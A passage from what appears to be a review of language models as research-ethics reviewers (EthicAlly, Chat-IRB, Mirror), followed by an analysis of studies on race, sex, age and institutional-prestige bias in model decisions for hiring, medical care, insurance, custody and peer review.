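A tester can avoid some of this difficulty by writing a known problem into a proposal and checking whether the model finds it. In *EthicAlly*, Grohmann (2025) did this with 25 fictional social science proposals. Grohmann, who heads the research ethics committee of the Ludwig Boltzmann Gesellschaft, an Austrian research organisation, built the EthicAlly tool to help researchers before they apply to a committee. The tool gives Claude Sonnet 4, a general-purpose model with no special training, the proposal, the country, the discipline and a detailed prompt that lists the principles to apply.

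In one of the proposals, the lead surgeon on a ward wants to interview patients about their recovery from joint surgery. EthicAlly reported that patients who depend on the surgeon for their care could not refuse freely, gave the study the highest risk score, and recommended an independent interviewer. Identifying this problem took judgement more than rule checking, since the consent procedure looked sound, with written consent and a promise that refusing would not affect treatment.

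EthicAlly found the planted problem in 24 of the 25 proposals, including some that ChatGPT had written under instructions to hide the problem from a committee. It found no problem in the remaining proposal, in which researchers offered homeless people incentives to take jobs. Grohmann considered the incentives an attempt to make homeless people conform to social norms, but accepts that many human reviewers would have agreed with EthicAlly.

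This is good evidence that a general-purpose model can notice a serious problem when the facts are in the proposal, but much weaker evidence of how the tool would perform in use. Grohmann chose the problems, built the tool and judged the answers, and another AI model wrote the proposals. Grohmann also reports no false-alarm rate. The report on the surgeon's study listed six concerns and several missing documents, and a longer report is more likely to include the problem the tester planted. Testing EthicAlly on harmless proposals would show whether it raises concerns when there are none to raise.

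A detailed prompt can also stop a model from applying rules too rigidly. One proposal involved undocumented migrants hiding from the police at an EU border, for whom a signed consent form could be dangerous. EthicAlly accepted spoken consent through an interpreter, which a strict signature requirement would have ruled out, and suggested asking for consent again as the research went on.

### The proposal to train a model for the job

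*Chat-IRB?*, by Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), argues that a prompt is not enough and proposes two rounds of additional training. The first would use research regulations, guidance and the scholarly literature on ethics review. The second would use one institution's own records, including past applications, questions to researchers, meeting minutes and decision letters.

The model would also retrieve documents. The institution stores its policies and past decisions as searchable passages, each converted into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a new application arrives, the system finds the passages closest in meaning and adds them to the prompt. Retrieval suits rules that change, because staff can replace a document in minutes, whereas a rule learned in training stays in the model until someone trains it again. Further training works better for habits that are hard to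 write down, such as how cautious a board usually is.

Porsdam Mann and colleagues suggest that such a model could screen applications for missing documents, write a first report for the reviewers, and warn a board when a decision departs from the board's past decisions. The board would still make the decision. After deployment, staff would compare the model's recommendations with the board's decisions and use the differences to train the model further.

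Training on past decisions is the most contested part of the plan. Grohmann objects that a model will copy a committee's prejudices along with its knowledge, citing biomedical committees that some social scientists suspect of bias against interviews and fieldwork. Porsdam Mann and colleagues acknowledge the risk and propose curating the records, testing for bias and auditing the model in use. These measures might catch a pattern someone thinks to look for. But the warnings about precedent would hinder a board trying to correct an old mistake, because they would flag its better decision as inconsistent.

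*Chat-IRB?* reports no experiment of its own and calls for pilot studies. Mirror tests part of the idea.

### How Mirror works

*Mirror* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2026) centres on EthicsLLM, a specialised model. The researchers made it by training Qwen3-8B, an open model that is small by current standards (8 billion parameters), on 41,218 questions with answers and reasoning. Doubao, another general-purpose model, generated this training set from about 22,000 books, papers, regulations and expert statements on ethics that the researchers had gathered. About a tenth of the questions came from regulations and guidelines.

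Mirror's expedited mode is for minimal-risk studies. It breaks regulations into rules with four parts: when the rule applies, who it binds, what action it covers, and whether that action is required, permitted or forbidden. For example, if a study recruits children (condition), the investigator (subject) must (obligation) obtain a guardian's consent (action). Experts check the conditions, where the automatic extraction makes the most errors.

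The system identifies the type of research in an application and the parties involved, then keeps every rule that could apply. For each rule, it retrieves the 20 most relevant passages of the application and narrows them to five. EthicsLLM then uses the rule and those five passages to assess whether the study complies, and gives a reason with the supporting text. Keeping every possible rule slows the process, but Ding and colleagues consider a missed obligation worse than an unnecessary check.

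The committee mode is for harder cases. Copies of the system play six experts, who cover ethics, life sciences, medicine, law, the study's own discipline and the public's interests. Each expert independently reviews the proposal on ten topics, such as consent, fairness and compensation. The experts then spend several rounds questioning another agent that plays the lead researcher. A secretary agent compiles the unresolved concerns into a report.

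This mode imitates a committee's procedure, but similar software plays all six roles, so their opinions are not independent. Simulating the researcher is another weakness, because an expert agent can drop a concern once it receives a satisfactory answer, and a language model can easily describe a safeguard that the real researcher never planned. An institution using this mode should put the agents' questions to the actual researcher.

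### Does the special training help?

Ding and colleagues first gave the models questions about ethics and regulation. They scored the fixed-answer questions automatically and used Doubao to grade the open-ended ones. They had also used Doubao to write the questions and the training answers, so the grading may have favoured a model that had learned to answer in Doubao's style.

When the models answered directly, EthicsLLM scored 76.1% on general research ethics and 66.1% on regulation, slightly ahead of GPT-4.1's 73.2% and 62.2%. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, EthicsLLM dropped to 69.3% and 62.9%. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger general-purpose model, reached 83.2% and 82.1%. Ding and colleagues think the reasoning examples used to train EthicsLLM clashed with how the original Qwen model already reasoned.

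General-purpose models have improved a great deal since DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025. EthicsLLM had a small lead over GPT-4.1, so it is very unlikely to beat a current frontier model on questions like these.

The test of the expedited mode is more favourable to special training. Experts marked the rule violations in 100 real, anonymised applications. The table shows what share of these violations each model found (recall) and what share of the violations it reported were real (precision). Ding and colleagues ran the general-purpose models twice, first on the application alone and then with Mirror's rules and retrieved passages.

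| Model | Application alone: recall | Application alone: precision | With Mirror's rules: recall | With Mirror's rules: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 12% | 18% | 55% | 61% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15% | 22% | 63% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18% | 33% | 46% | 85% |
| EthicsLLM | not tested | not tested | 94% | 76% |

Supplying the rules made a big difference to every model. GPT-4.1 found about four times as many violations with them, so a board that pastes an application into a chatbot without the rules should expect poor results. EthicsLLM is Qwen3-8B after ethics training, which raised recall from 55% to 94% when both models had the same rules and passages. Even then, about one in four of the violations EthicsLLM reported was false, so someone would have to check them all.

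It is harder to predict whether that gain would hold up against current models. Ding and colleagues switched off written reasoning for this test and did not include DeepSeek-R1, which had done best on the questions. The applications were also mostly ordinary life-science studies. Running a current general-purpose model on the same 100 files, with the same rules and reasoning switched on, would resolve most of the uncertainty.

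The evidence for the committee mode is weaker. Senior ethics experts wrote ten fictional proposals, and other experts compared the outputs without giving scores. The paper describes two of the cases. In a family study of a hereditary disease, Mirror flagged the risk that genetic tests might reveal that a child was not biologically related to a parent, while two general-purpose models listed only the usual concerns about consent and data. In a trial of a herbal formula, Mirror flagged the need for safety evidence on each ingredient, while the other models found no major problem. Both points were missing from the proposals and worth raising, but two selected examples can't show how often Mirror finds such omissions.

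*Chat-IRB?* says that models with specialised training typically beat general-purpose ones at tasks such as medical diagnosis and legal analysis. But in *Performance and Hallucination Analysis of Large Language Models on European Anesthesiology Examinations*, the general-purpose models Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 scored between 91% and 93% on a set of 100 questions. The study included no specialised model, so it doesn't show which kind is better, but scores this high leave a specialised model little room to improve on that exam.

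The advantage of a specialised model probably depends on the text used to train it. EthicsLLM was trained on published books, papers and regulations, and the next general-purpose model's training data may include most of them. Developers of general-purpose models never see an institution's minutes and decision letters. If specialised models keep an advantage, it will most likely come from records of this kind, which Ding and colleagues say were underrepresented in Mirror's training and testing. An institution can also run a small model on its own computers, which avoids sending confidential protocols to an outside company.

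### Over-reliance, local context and commercial boards

Critics worry that a reviewer who receives a finished report from a model will think less about the proposal. Porsdam Mann and colleagues share this worry and propose training reviewers, putting reminders in the reports, and setting clear rules for when human judgement takes precedence. They offer no evidence that these measures work. Over-reliance would also undermine their plan to improve the model by studying its disagreements with the board. If reviewers usually accept its recommendations, there will be few disagreements to learn from, and the model will appear more accurate than it is.

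Hey and colleagues are less concerned because they recommend models for researchers who are still designing a study. They argue that many of these researchers do so little ethical thinking that a model is unlikely to reduce it, though they acknowledge that nobody has tested this. A researcher who receives a false alarm loses a few minutes, and the board will still review the study. When the board itself relies on the model, there may be no later check to catch a missed danger.

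*Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review of IRB, IBC, and IACUC applications* accepts that people have died or been harmed in studies that human boards approved without AI, but argues that this does not justify a tool that adds more errors or new kinds of error. It also argues that human mistakes occur within a system of professional responsibility, where someone can be held accountable. The first argument is partly empirical, because a tool that added a few new errors but removed many old ones would protect participants better overall. Only a comparison of boards with and without the tool could show whether that happens.

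The dispute over local context is harder to settle with data. A consent procedure that is acceptable in one community may be unsuitable in another because of differences in education, income or custom. Porsdam Mann and colleagues reply that an institution can give the model its own policies and past decisions, and add anything that turns out to be missing. But the review would miss unwritten knowledge, such as a board member's knowledge that people in a particular town distrust the local hospital, unless that member still reads the applications.

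Greater consistency between boards is also not always better, because local contexts differ. A model that made two boards agree would help if one had misread a regulation, but it would do harm if they disagreed because their participants face different risks. Porsdam Mann and colleagues expect a model to make each board more consistent with itself over time, but doubt that it would make different boards agree about social and behavioural research, where risks such as reputational damage are more subjective.

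Critics quoted by Zhao (2025), in *Ethicists flirt with AI to review human research*, fear that commercial boards, which review studies for a fee, would use AI to put efficiency ahead of thoroughness. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank that favours wider use of independent boards, points out that they must meet the same federal requirements as university boards. It also says that they compete on speed and service, which is what worries the critics. Advarra, a commercial review company, says in *New Paper Makes the Case for AI-Specific Guidance in Research Oversight* (2026) that AI can make reviews more efficient and consistent but needs clearer guidance.

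Any board with a faster tool can spend the saved time on difficult studies or take on more work with the same staff. Taking on more work can tempt universities as well as companies, because both have backlogs and budgets. An institution that pays an outside board could ask how long its members spend on each kind of study before and after the board starts using AI, and how often they overrule the model.

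## Race, gender and age in model decisions

Many of the files that institutions give to assessor models describe a person. They usually contain a name, pronouns and dates, from which a reader can often guess the person's race, sex and age. In matched-application tests, these details sometimes change a model's verdict. In hiring, the shift is usually a few percentage points or less, and its direction depends on the model and the question. Results from recent hiring tests are most consistent for age, where models tend to favour younger applicants.

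### How a name can change a verdict

A model can treat two names differently without having a rule about race. In the first stage of training, it learns which words often occur together, and some names appear more often than others near particular jobs, places and events. When the model later processes a résumé, the name slightly changes the probability of everything that follows, including the final "yes" or "no". Pronouns and dialect can have the same effect. Young and Matthews cite research in which models made racially biased decisions based on a person's dialect alone.

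Tests of base models show the effects of these associations before developers try to correct them. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten open models before and after post-training. Before post-training, Google's Gemma 3 called back Black applicants 7.1 percentage points less often than White applicants with the same profile. For IBM's Granite 4, the gap was 6.5 points. Afterwards, Gemma's gap was 0.2 points, and Granite favoured Black applicants by 1.0 point.

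Post-training may also cause a model to overcorrect for bias. Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o 70 kinds of yes-or-no request, such as a loan, a visa or a job offer, and varied the applicant's background, sex and age. Both models were more likely to answer yes for African-American applicants than for European-American ones. In English, the effect was two to three times as large when the prompt stated the background as when only a name suggested it. An explicit label may trigger the caution that developers train into a model, but the difference may also arise because a name is a weaker clue.

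Sometimes a demographic signal also reflects a real difference between applicants. Bone and colleagues signalled age by changing only the graduation year in the profile. Someone who graduated in 1995 and lists the same jobs as a 2018 graduate has more years to account for. A model that rates the older applicant lower may be responding partly to an apparent career gap, and this test cannot separate that from a response to age itself.

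### Hiring

An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 fictitious résumés for 20 entry-level jobs. They drew the education, experience and skills at random from real-world distributions and added names that signalled sex and race. On a scale of 0 to 100, Black women scored 0.38 points higher than comparable White men, White women scored 0.22 higher, and Black men scored 0.30 lower.

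The advantage for Black women nearly cancelled the penalty for Black men, so Black applicants as a whole scored only 0.07 points below White applicants. An auditor who compared applicants only by race would have missed almost all of both effects.

GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so an average loss of 0.3 points could mean that about 6 in 100 Black men lost five points and the rest lost nothing. Some of those losses would put an applicant below a cutoff. If an employer shortlisted everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants would pass. Black men would be 1.4 percentage points less likely to pass than comparable White men, while White women would be 1.4 percentage points more likely and Black women 1.7.

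The published version (*PNAS Nexus*, 2025) added GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025), the researchers' own summary, reports that all five models favoured women. It is inconsistent about how many penalised Black men, giving "most" in one place and all five in another. An earlier simulation described in Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* also found that some systems discriminated, especially against Black men.

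*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* found the opposite on race. It had 14 models answer yes or no to each profile in a pair, and only GPT-3.5 favoured White-sounding names. GPT-3.5 gave the two profiles different answers in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs, choosing the White-sounding name in 953 and the Black-sounding name in 443. The gap of 2.12 percentage points is about a third larger than the 1.6 points that economists found among human employers after adjusting for employer and occupation.

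Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no detectable gap. Two of the nine results would not be statistically significant under a stricter correction for testing many models. Most of the newer models also favoured women. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gap, at 5.80 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini treated men and women about equally.

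The two studies' results differ even for the same model. GPT-3.5 favoured women when An and colleagues asked for a score, but it favoured men by 1.92 points in the yes-or-no test. It also gave men higher salaries in the experiment by Keita and colleagues. Llama 3.3 70B had no detectable racial gap in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, but in *FAIRE* (2025), which compared résumé scores, it rated Asian and Black résumés about 0.35 points below the originals. An employer therefore cannot assume that a model's result on one bias test will hold for a different prompt.

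Most hiring audits test only race and sex. The few that include age have fairly consistently found that models favour younger applicants. Bone and colleagues found that, after post-training, all ten models they tested called back older applicants less often than younger ones, by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points. Huijzer and Chen also found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o favoured younger people across 70 kinds of request. Their estimates imply that when an English prompt stated the applicant's background and sex, GPT-4o's probability of answering yes to a typical request was about 88% for a European-American man of 65 and 91% for one of 25.

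### Emergency care and pain

In April 2025, *Nature Medicine* published a test of nine models on 1,000 emergency cases. The researchers wrote 32 versions of each case, changing the patient's social background and keeping the clinical details the same, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. According to Mount Sinai's account of the study, *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients and more often recommended no further tests for low-income patients.

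Models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients labelled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients about six to seven times as often as for other groups.

Some of these labels could properly affect care. A doctor might keep a homeless patient in hospital longer because the patient has nowhere to recover. The income result is much harder to justify, since a patient's salary does not show whether a scan is medically necessary. A higher urgency level gets a patient seen sooner, but more care is not always an advantage, because an unnecessary invasive procedure only adds risk.

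In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on GPT-5 with 500 cases and found no improvement over GPT-4o. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in every case, regardless of the patient's symptoms. GPT-4o had done so in 41% to 73% of cases for comparable groups.

Racial bias seems even more likely in decisions about pain treatment, because doctors have long undertreated pain in minority patients. In one study, half of the White medical students and residents held false beliefs about biological differences between Black and White people. A model trained on medical and popular writing could easily learn the same bias.

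In November 2026, Young and Matthews tested whether a patient's race or sex affected how 17 models, in 24 configurations, assessed and treated pain. They gave the models six cases of their own, and most configurations also received 50 cases written by a clinician. They varied the patient's race and sex, either stating them or suggesting them with a name. The models rated the pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give an opioid. Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons, so some were likely to look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, no difference remained statistically significant.

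On the clinician's cases, no group's average pain rating differed from that of White men by more than 0.17 points. Six differences did pass a less strict correction applied to each configuration separately, and all six favoured Black patients. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on offered opioids to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to White men.

The opioid results are less reassuring than the pain ratings because the estimates are less precise. Even on the clinician's cases, the data could not rule out differences of around 15 points for some groups. But the choice of model affected the dose far more than the patient's identity did. The same White male patients received the high dose in 6% of one model's responses and 93% of another's, and a hospital that audited only for racial bias could approve both models.

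Medical tests have had mixed results. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found that Qwen suggested women needed less pain medication. Young and Matthews tested several Qwen models, among others, and found no consistent difference between women's and men's pain ratings. They also cite a triage audit in which homelessness, psychiatric history and substance use led models to change patients' priority in harmful ways, while race, language and insurance did not. A hospital that tests only for race and sex bias could miss these larger effects.

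### Insurance claims

*Beyond the Binary*, a July 2026 audit by Huang, Shamim and colleagues, tested six models on car insurance claims. The models received photographs and details of 1,388 damaged vehicles and were asked whether each claim was eligible, how severe the damage was and how much to pay. The gender field on the claim read "Male", "Female", "Non-binary" or "Not Specified". Huang and colleagues also ran each claim with and without the claimant's name, and with and without a written account of the accident.

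No model showed a statistically significant difference in how it treated men and women when it had both the claimant's name and the written account. Across all conditions, only nine of 432 comparisons were significant, and GPT-4o produced seven of them. When GPT-4o had the name but no written account, it awarded men an average of $128 more than women and "Not Specified" claimants $288 more than women.

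Three of the models, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, had no significant gaps. This is fairly strong evidence in their favour, because the test was large and used much the same information as an insurer would.

The result for "Not Specified" is harder to interpret because each gender category had only one name (James, Mary, Alex or Taylor). GPT-4o may have responded to the name "Taylor" more than to the gender field. When Huang and colleagues removed the names, the advantage for "Not Specified" was no longer significant, which fits this explanation.

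### Child custody

There is much less evidence on family law. In *Gender Bias in LLMs*, Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026) described a Czech divorce to four models and asked how the parents should divide the children's time. One parent had a serious problem, such as heavy drinking, drug use or violence. The parents were named Adam and Eve in one version and "Parent1" and "Parent2" in the other. The table gives the average percentage of time each model assigned to the parent with the problem.

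| Model | Adam | Parent1 | Eve | Parent2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 31.4 | 32.8 | 35.4 | 31.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.3 | 31.7 | 48.9 | 34.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.5 | 27.3 | 33.0 | 30.2 |
| Llama 3.3 | 37.7 | 38.5 | 40.7 | 41.6 |

Every model gave Eve more time than Adam, but she had also taken parental leave and earned less than he did. A better comparison is between Eve and Parent2, whose files differed only in the name. Claude gave Eve 14 points more than Parent2, GPT-5 nano and Gemini gave her about 3 to 4 points more, and Llama gave her slightly less.

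In the case where one parent moves the children to Prague without the other's consent, Claude gave Eve 41 points more time than Adam. When the parents were labelled Parent1 and Parent2, it still gave Parent2 31 points more, so the names account for only about 10 points of the gap. The rest comes from the other facts in the file. One of these is parental leave, which may be a legitimate reason to give a parent more time but may also lead the model to treat Parent2 as the mother.

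Some of Claude's other averages look odd. When the parent with the problem had been violent toward the other parent, Claude gave Parent2 a 30% share of the time and Eve 68%. Accidentally swapping the two parents' shares would produce similar figures. Harašta and colleagues generally did not keep the raw answers, so such a mistake is difficult to rule out, and correcting it would remove much of Claude's gap. They call their results preliminary and report no significance tests.

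A model trained on older text could plausibly favor mothers in custody cases. Czech courts gave mothers sole custody in 86.6% of cases in 2012 and 64.5% in 2024. A model that learned the earlier practice could give parents outdated expectations of court decisions.

### Whether newer models are biased in the other direction

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* describes its results as a reversal, from favouring White applicants and men in 2023 to favouring Black applicants and women, or neither, from 2024 onward. Results from 13 models by eight developers give good support to the later half of this claim. But the study's only 2023 model is GPT-3.5, which An and colleagues found favoured women. Their 2025 results also suggest that at least some 2024 models still marked Black men down.

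The usual explanation is that developers overcorrected in post-training. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* proposes this but compares different models, which also had different training text. Bone and colleagues test it more directly by comparing each model before and after post-training. On average, post-training shifted callbacks toward Black applicants and women by 1.1 to 1.5 points, but without Gemma and Granite the racial shift was close to zero.

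Overcorrection in post-training therefore can't be the whole explanation. In most of these models, any racial preference after post-training was probably already there in the base model. Newer base models may learn some of the corrected behaviour from text that earlier chatbots wrote, but none of these studies tests this.

Other fields show no steady trend. Early tests found that GPT-2 and GPT-3 varied pain treatment by race and sex, whereas the models in the 2026 audit mostly did not. GPT-5 had one significant gap in the insurance test, compared with GPT-4o's seven, but it was no better on the emergency cases and worse on several measures. An institution that switches to a newer model needs to repeat its own test.

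### When many employers use similar models

Human employers differ in their biases, so an applicant unfairly rejected by one firm may do better at the next. If most firms screen with similar models, the next firm may make the same mistake. Bone and colleagues call this a monocultural bias, by analogy with a field of identical plants that a single disease can destroy.

The study used 760 pairs of fictitious applicants, ten for each of 76 occupations, based on data from real vacancies and career profiles. In each pair, one applicant appeared in eight versions that covered every combination of Black or White, male or female, and under 35 or over 45. Each model chose between the two applicants 20 times per version, with each applicant listed first in half the runs. The callback rate is the share of those 20 runs in which the model chose the applicant whose details varied.

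Bone and colleagues count an applicant as "systemically excluded" if at least nine of the ten models give them a callback rate below 50%. This is slightly weaker than rejection by every model, because one model may still favour the applicant and the others may choose them in some runs. The table compares the models before and after post-training.

| | Base models | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
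| Applicants excluded | 5.6% | 17.3% |
| Exclusion in the least affected group | 2.9% | 12.2% |
| Exclusion in the most affected group | 8.3% | 21.7% |
| Variation in callbacks explained by fit with the job | 9.3% | 16.5% |
| Variation explained by race, sex and age | 1.5% | 1.6% |

Exclusion tripled as the models got better at the task. After post-training, the applicant's job titles, degree and skills explained much more of the variation in callbacks, while race, sex and age explained about as little as before. The improvement and the rise in exclusion are connected because models that all get better at identifying the stronger applicant also agree more often on which one to reject.

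Greater accuracy can increase the share of applicants whom almost every model rejects, even when the models have no demographic bias and make their mistakes independently. Suppose ten such models each choose between the same two applicants. If each picks the stronger applicant 60% of the time, at least nine will reject the weaker one in about 4.6% of pairs. If each is right 80% of the time, that figure rises to 37.6%. Among all applicants, weaker and stronger, the share rejected by at least nine models rises nearly eightfold, from about 2.4% to 18.8%.

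To separate agreement about race, sex and age from agreement about applicants' other qualities, Bone and colleagues averaged each applicant's callbacks over all eight versions, which removes the demographic effects, and measured how closely the models' averages matched. After post-training, the average correlation between two models rose by 0.377 for these averages, but by only 0.092 for the changes that the demographic details caused. Most of the extra exclusion therefore comes from agreement about the applicants' other qualities.

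Differences between the demographic groups can't come from merit, because each group contains the same 760 applicants. These differences follow age more than race or sex. After post-training, the exclusion rate averaged 20.1% for the older versions of the applicants and 14.5% for the younger ones. Post-training reduced callbacks for older applicants by 3.6 percentage points overall, and eight of the ten models moved in that direction. Granite 4 went from no age gap to a 10-point gap against older applicants.

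In Olmo, an open model whose developer publishes intermediate versions, most of the age shift appeared during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers. The same stage brought the largest improvement in choosing suitable applicants, so developers can't skip it to avoid the age bias without losing that improvement.

Post-training made exclusion more unequal by one measure and less unequal by another. The gap between the exclusion rates of the most and least affected groups grew from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points, but the ratio between them fell from nearly three to less than two. Bone and colleagues emphasise the wider gap, which matters more if the concern is how many additional people are excluded.

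The study shows a real risk, but it doesn't estimate how many people are shut out of work. Each applicant faced only one rival, and someone who loses to a strong rival ten times might beat a weaker one at another firm. Employers also don't normally screen with base models, so applicants have not experienced a rise from 5.6% to 17.3%. The base models' rate is low partly because they choose erratically. A more useful comparison would have a varied group of human recruiters judge the same applicants.

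The models were also small, with 14 to 35 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), because each had to fit on a single graphics processor. Larger commercial models might agree more, since they are probably better at judging fit, or they might agree less if their developers train them differently. The applicant profiles listed job titles, skills and degrees, without the free text of a real résumé, and all the jobs typically required a bachelor's degree.

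A single employer cannot detect this problem by auditing its own model, because the harm depends on what other employers use. Bone and colleagues want regulators to run standard audits that measure how closely the biases of different firms' models match. They also suggest that firms post-train models on their own data so that the models differ more. Greater variety could help applicants who lose out because of a shared error, but it would not be worthwhile if it came from making the models less accurate.

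### Removing names

Deleting names from a file before giving it to the model takes very little effort, and the Czech results suggest that it can reduce bias. Replacing the names Adam and Eve with neutral labels reduced the gap between the parents from 17.6 to 2.8 points in Claude and from 7.5 to 2.9 in Gemini. In Llama, the gap was about 3 points with or without the names.

But other clues to a person's identity remain. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* describes a résumé's wording as one of the richest sources of clues to the writer's sex. Young and Matthews cite a study in which applicants' identities leaked, across nine open models, through the wording of anonymised résumés. A graduation year suggests an applicant's age, and membership of a women's rowing club indicates sex more clearly than many first names do.

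An institution can also remove some of these clues, but if it removes too many, it deletes evidence it needs. Cutting the rowing club from an application may remove the only example of leadership. Hiding dates makes it hard to judge experience. In medicine, a patient's age and sex are often necessary for a safe decision, so removing them could do more harm than the bias.

Removing names can also change which gender a model favours. In the insurance test, GPT-4o favoured "Not Specified" claimants over women when names were included. Without names but with a written account, it favoured non-binary claimants over men by $236. With neither names nor an account, no model had a significant gap, even though the gender field remained.

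*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with and without names and found that having any name could change the score. A fast version of Gemini scored one weak résumé lower with a Black, Hispanic or White name than with no name, while a fast version of Claude scored two stronger résumés higher with a name from any of the three groups. Employers should therefore remove names from every résumé or from none. If they remove only some, perhaps because their software misses names in an unusual format, applicants could gain or lose points simply because their names were left in.

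The institution should still keep the names and any demographic records where the model has no access to them. Without them, it cannot check whether the anonymised process treats groups differently.

### Telling the model to be fair

Another simple remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt. Huijzer and Chen tried telling the model to ignore age, name, sex and ethnicity, warning it that a bad decision could damage someone's life, and giving it the role of an expert in unbiased decisions. Other instructions combined these and added steps to follow. For each instruction, they measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest chances of a yes.

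The best instruction reduced that gap by 27% on average. A gap of 10 percentage points would shrink to about 7, which is useful but leaves most of the gap. In English, every instruction reduced GPT-4o's bias, but not every instruction reduced GPT-3.5's, so newer models may respond better. UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that prompting reduced bias in 67% of GPT-4o's cases in the *Nature Medicine* study. That figure is the share of cases that improved and doesn't measure how much they improved.

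General statements about fairness may do little to reduce bias. An and colleagues added real job advertisements to their GPT-3.5 prompt, with and without an equal-opportunity statement, and the biases remained either way. Such a statement describes the employer's policy but gives the model no specific instruction for scoring a résumé.

In their other experiment, Huijzer and Chen had the models summarise each request, used a program to mask the demographic words in the summary, and then asked the models for a decision based on the masked summary. They found little bias in these decisions, apart from some age differences with GPT-3.5 in English. They designed this as a test of the summaries, but an institution could use the same steps to judge real files. It would have to check that the summaries keep the facts on which a decision depends, since an unusual qualification left out of the summary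 can't count towards the decision.

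## Prestige, writing style and machine-written text

An employer that deletes names from its files usually leaves in the applicant's university, job titles, publications and prose. These are harder to deal with than names because they can be evidence of ability. A famous laboratory probably employs better researchers than an unknown one, and a clear summary may come from someone who thinks clearly. The problem starts when a model treats such evidence as quality itself, for example by giving the same paper a higher score because its author works at Harvard.

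A model can learn to favour prestigious universities from its training text, where their names often appear near prizes, discoveries and senior posts. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested for this by having GPT-4.1 nano write 8,000 CVs, each from only a name, a field and a university. The model gave tenure (a permanent post) far more often to people at Harvard and Stanford than to people at two lesser-known state universities. In reality, tenure is more common at less research-intensive institutions. Post-training has probably done little to correct this bias, since developers have concentrated on traits such as race and sex.

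### Universities and journals

Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026), in *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, measured how many points a famous name adds to a candidate's score. They gave 30 evaluation tasks to Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks involved scholarships, research jobs, business loans, health research grants and development proposals. The models scored each candidate from 0 to 10. The credentials stayed the same while the name, university or journal changed. The study consisted of three experiments with 1,440 requests each.

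| Change to the file | Average change in score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| MIT instead of the University of Guayaquil, Ecuador | +0.30 | 0.18 to 0.42 |
| Arabic name instead of an English one | +0.09 | −0.02 to 0.20 |
| Latino name instead of an English one | +0.07 | −0.03 to 0.18 |
| More prestigious university, averaged over countries | +0.19 | 0.09 to 0.28 |
| University in the US instead of Latin America, averaged over prestige | +0.13 | 0.04 to 0.22 |
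| Article in *Nature* instead of a little-known journal | +1.94 | 1.81 to 2.06 |

In the first two experiments, every model's average for each university fell between 7.0 and 8.4 on a ten-point scale, so a gap of 0.3 points could move a candidate several places down a ranking.

The name differences were not statistically significant, but that is not enough to support Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache's conclusion that post-training has eliminated measurable discrimination by name. They used one name per group, and the interval for the Arabic name includes differences as large as the prestige effect in the fourth row.

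The journal had the largest effect on scores, and it also changed how much the university mattered. Candidates from MIT scored 0.53 points higher than those from Guayaquil when they had published in the little-known journal, but only 0.15 points higher when the article was in *Nature*. This may be partly because candidates with a *Nature* article already scored close to 8, which left less room for MIT to raise their scores.

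Some of the journal effect is probably legitimate, since *Nature* rejects most of what it receives. The comparison was also extreme, because the other journal was *Neutrosophic Computing and Machine Learning*, which covers a niche branch of logic. Leyva-Vázquez edits that journal, and the paper discloses this and points out that the result is unfavorable to the journal. A model scoring a health researcher may have marked the candidate down as much for an off-topic publication as for an obscure one. A mid-ranking medical journal would have been a better test.

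The university results are based on only four institutions in three countries. The tasks also named each university's city, so the models could have been responding partly to the city.

### Peer review

Howell and colleagues tested whether author prestige affects a language model's peer review. They had GPT-4o-mini play an editor and a reviewer for ten papers already published in *PNAS*, a leading science journal. Each paper carried one of 40 invented author names and one of four affiliations: Harvard, Stanford, Bridgewater State University or California State University, Stanislaus.

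The two less famous universities lowered the editor's quality score by 1.0% and the reviewer's by 0.6%. The reviewer also recommended rejection slightly more often, in 7.2% of cases instead of 6.7%, but this difference is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The rejection penalty for women relative to men was 1.6 percentage points larger at the less famous universities than at the famous ones, and this difference remains significant after the correction.

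These effects are small, but all ten papers were good enough for a leading journal, so few were close to rejection. *Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) used a more realistic mix of 252 papers submitted to ICLR, a large AI conference that had rejected half of them. Nine models rated each paper under the names of eight highly ranked and eight lower-ranked universities.

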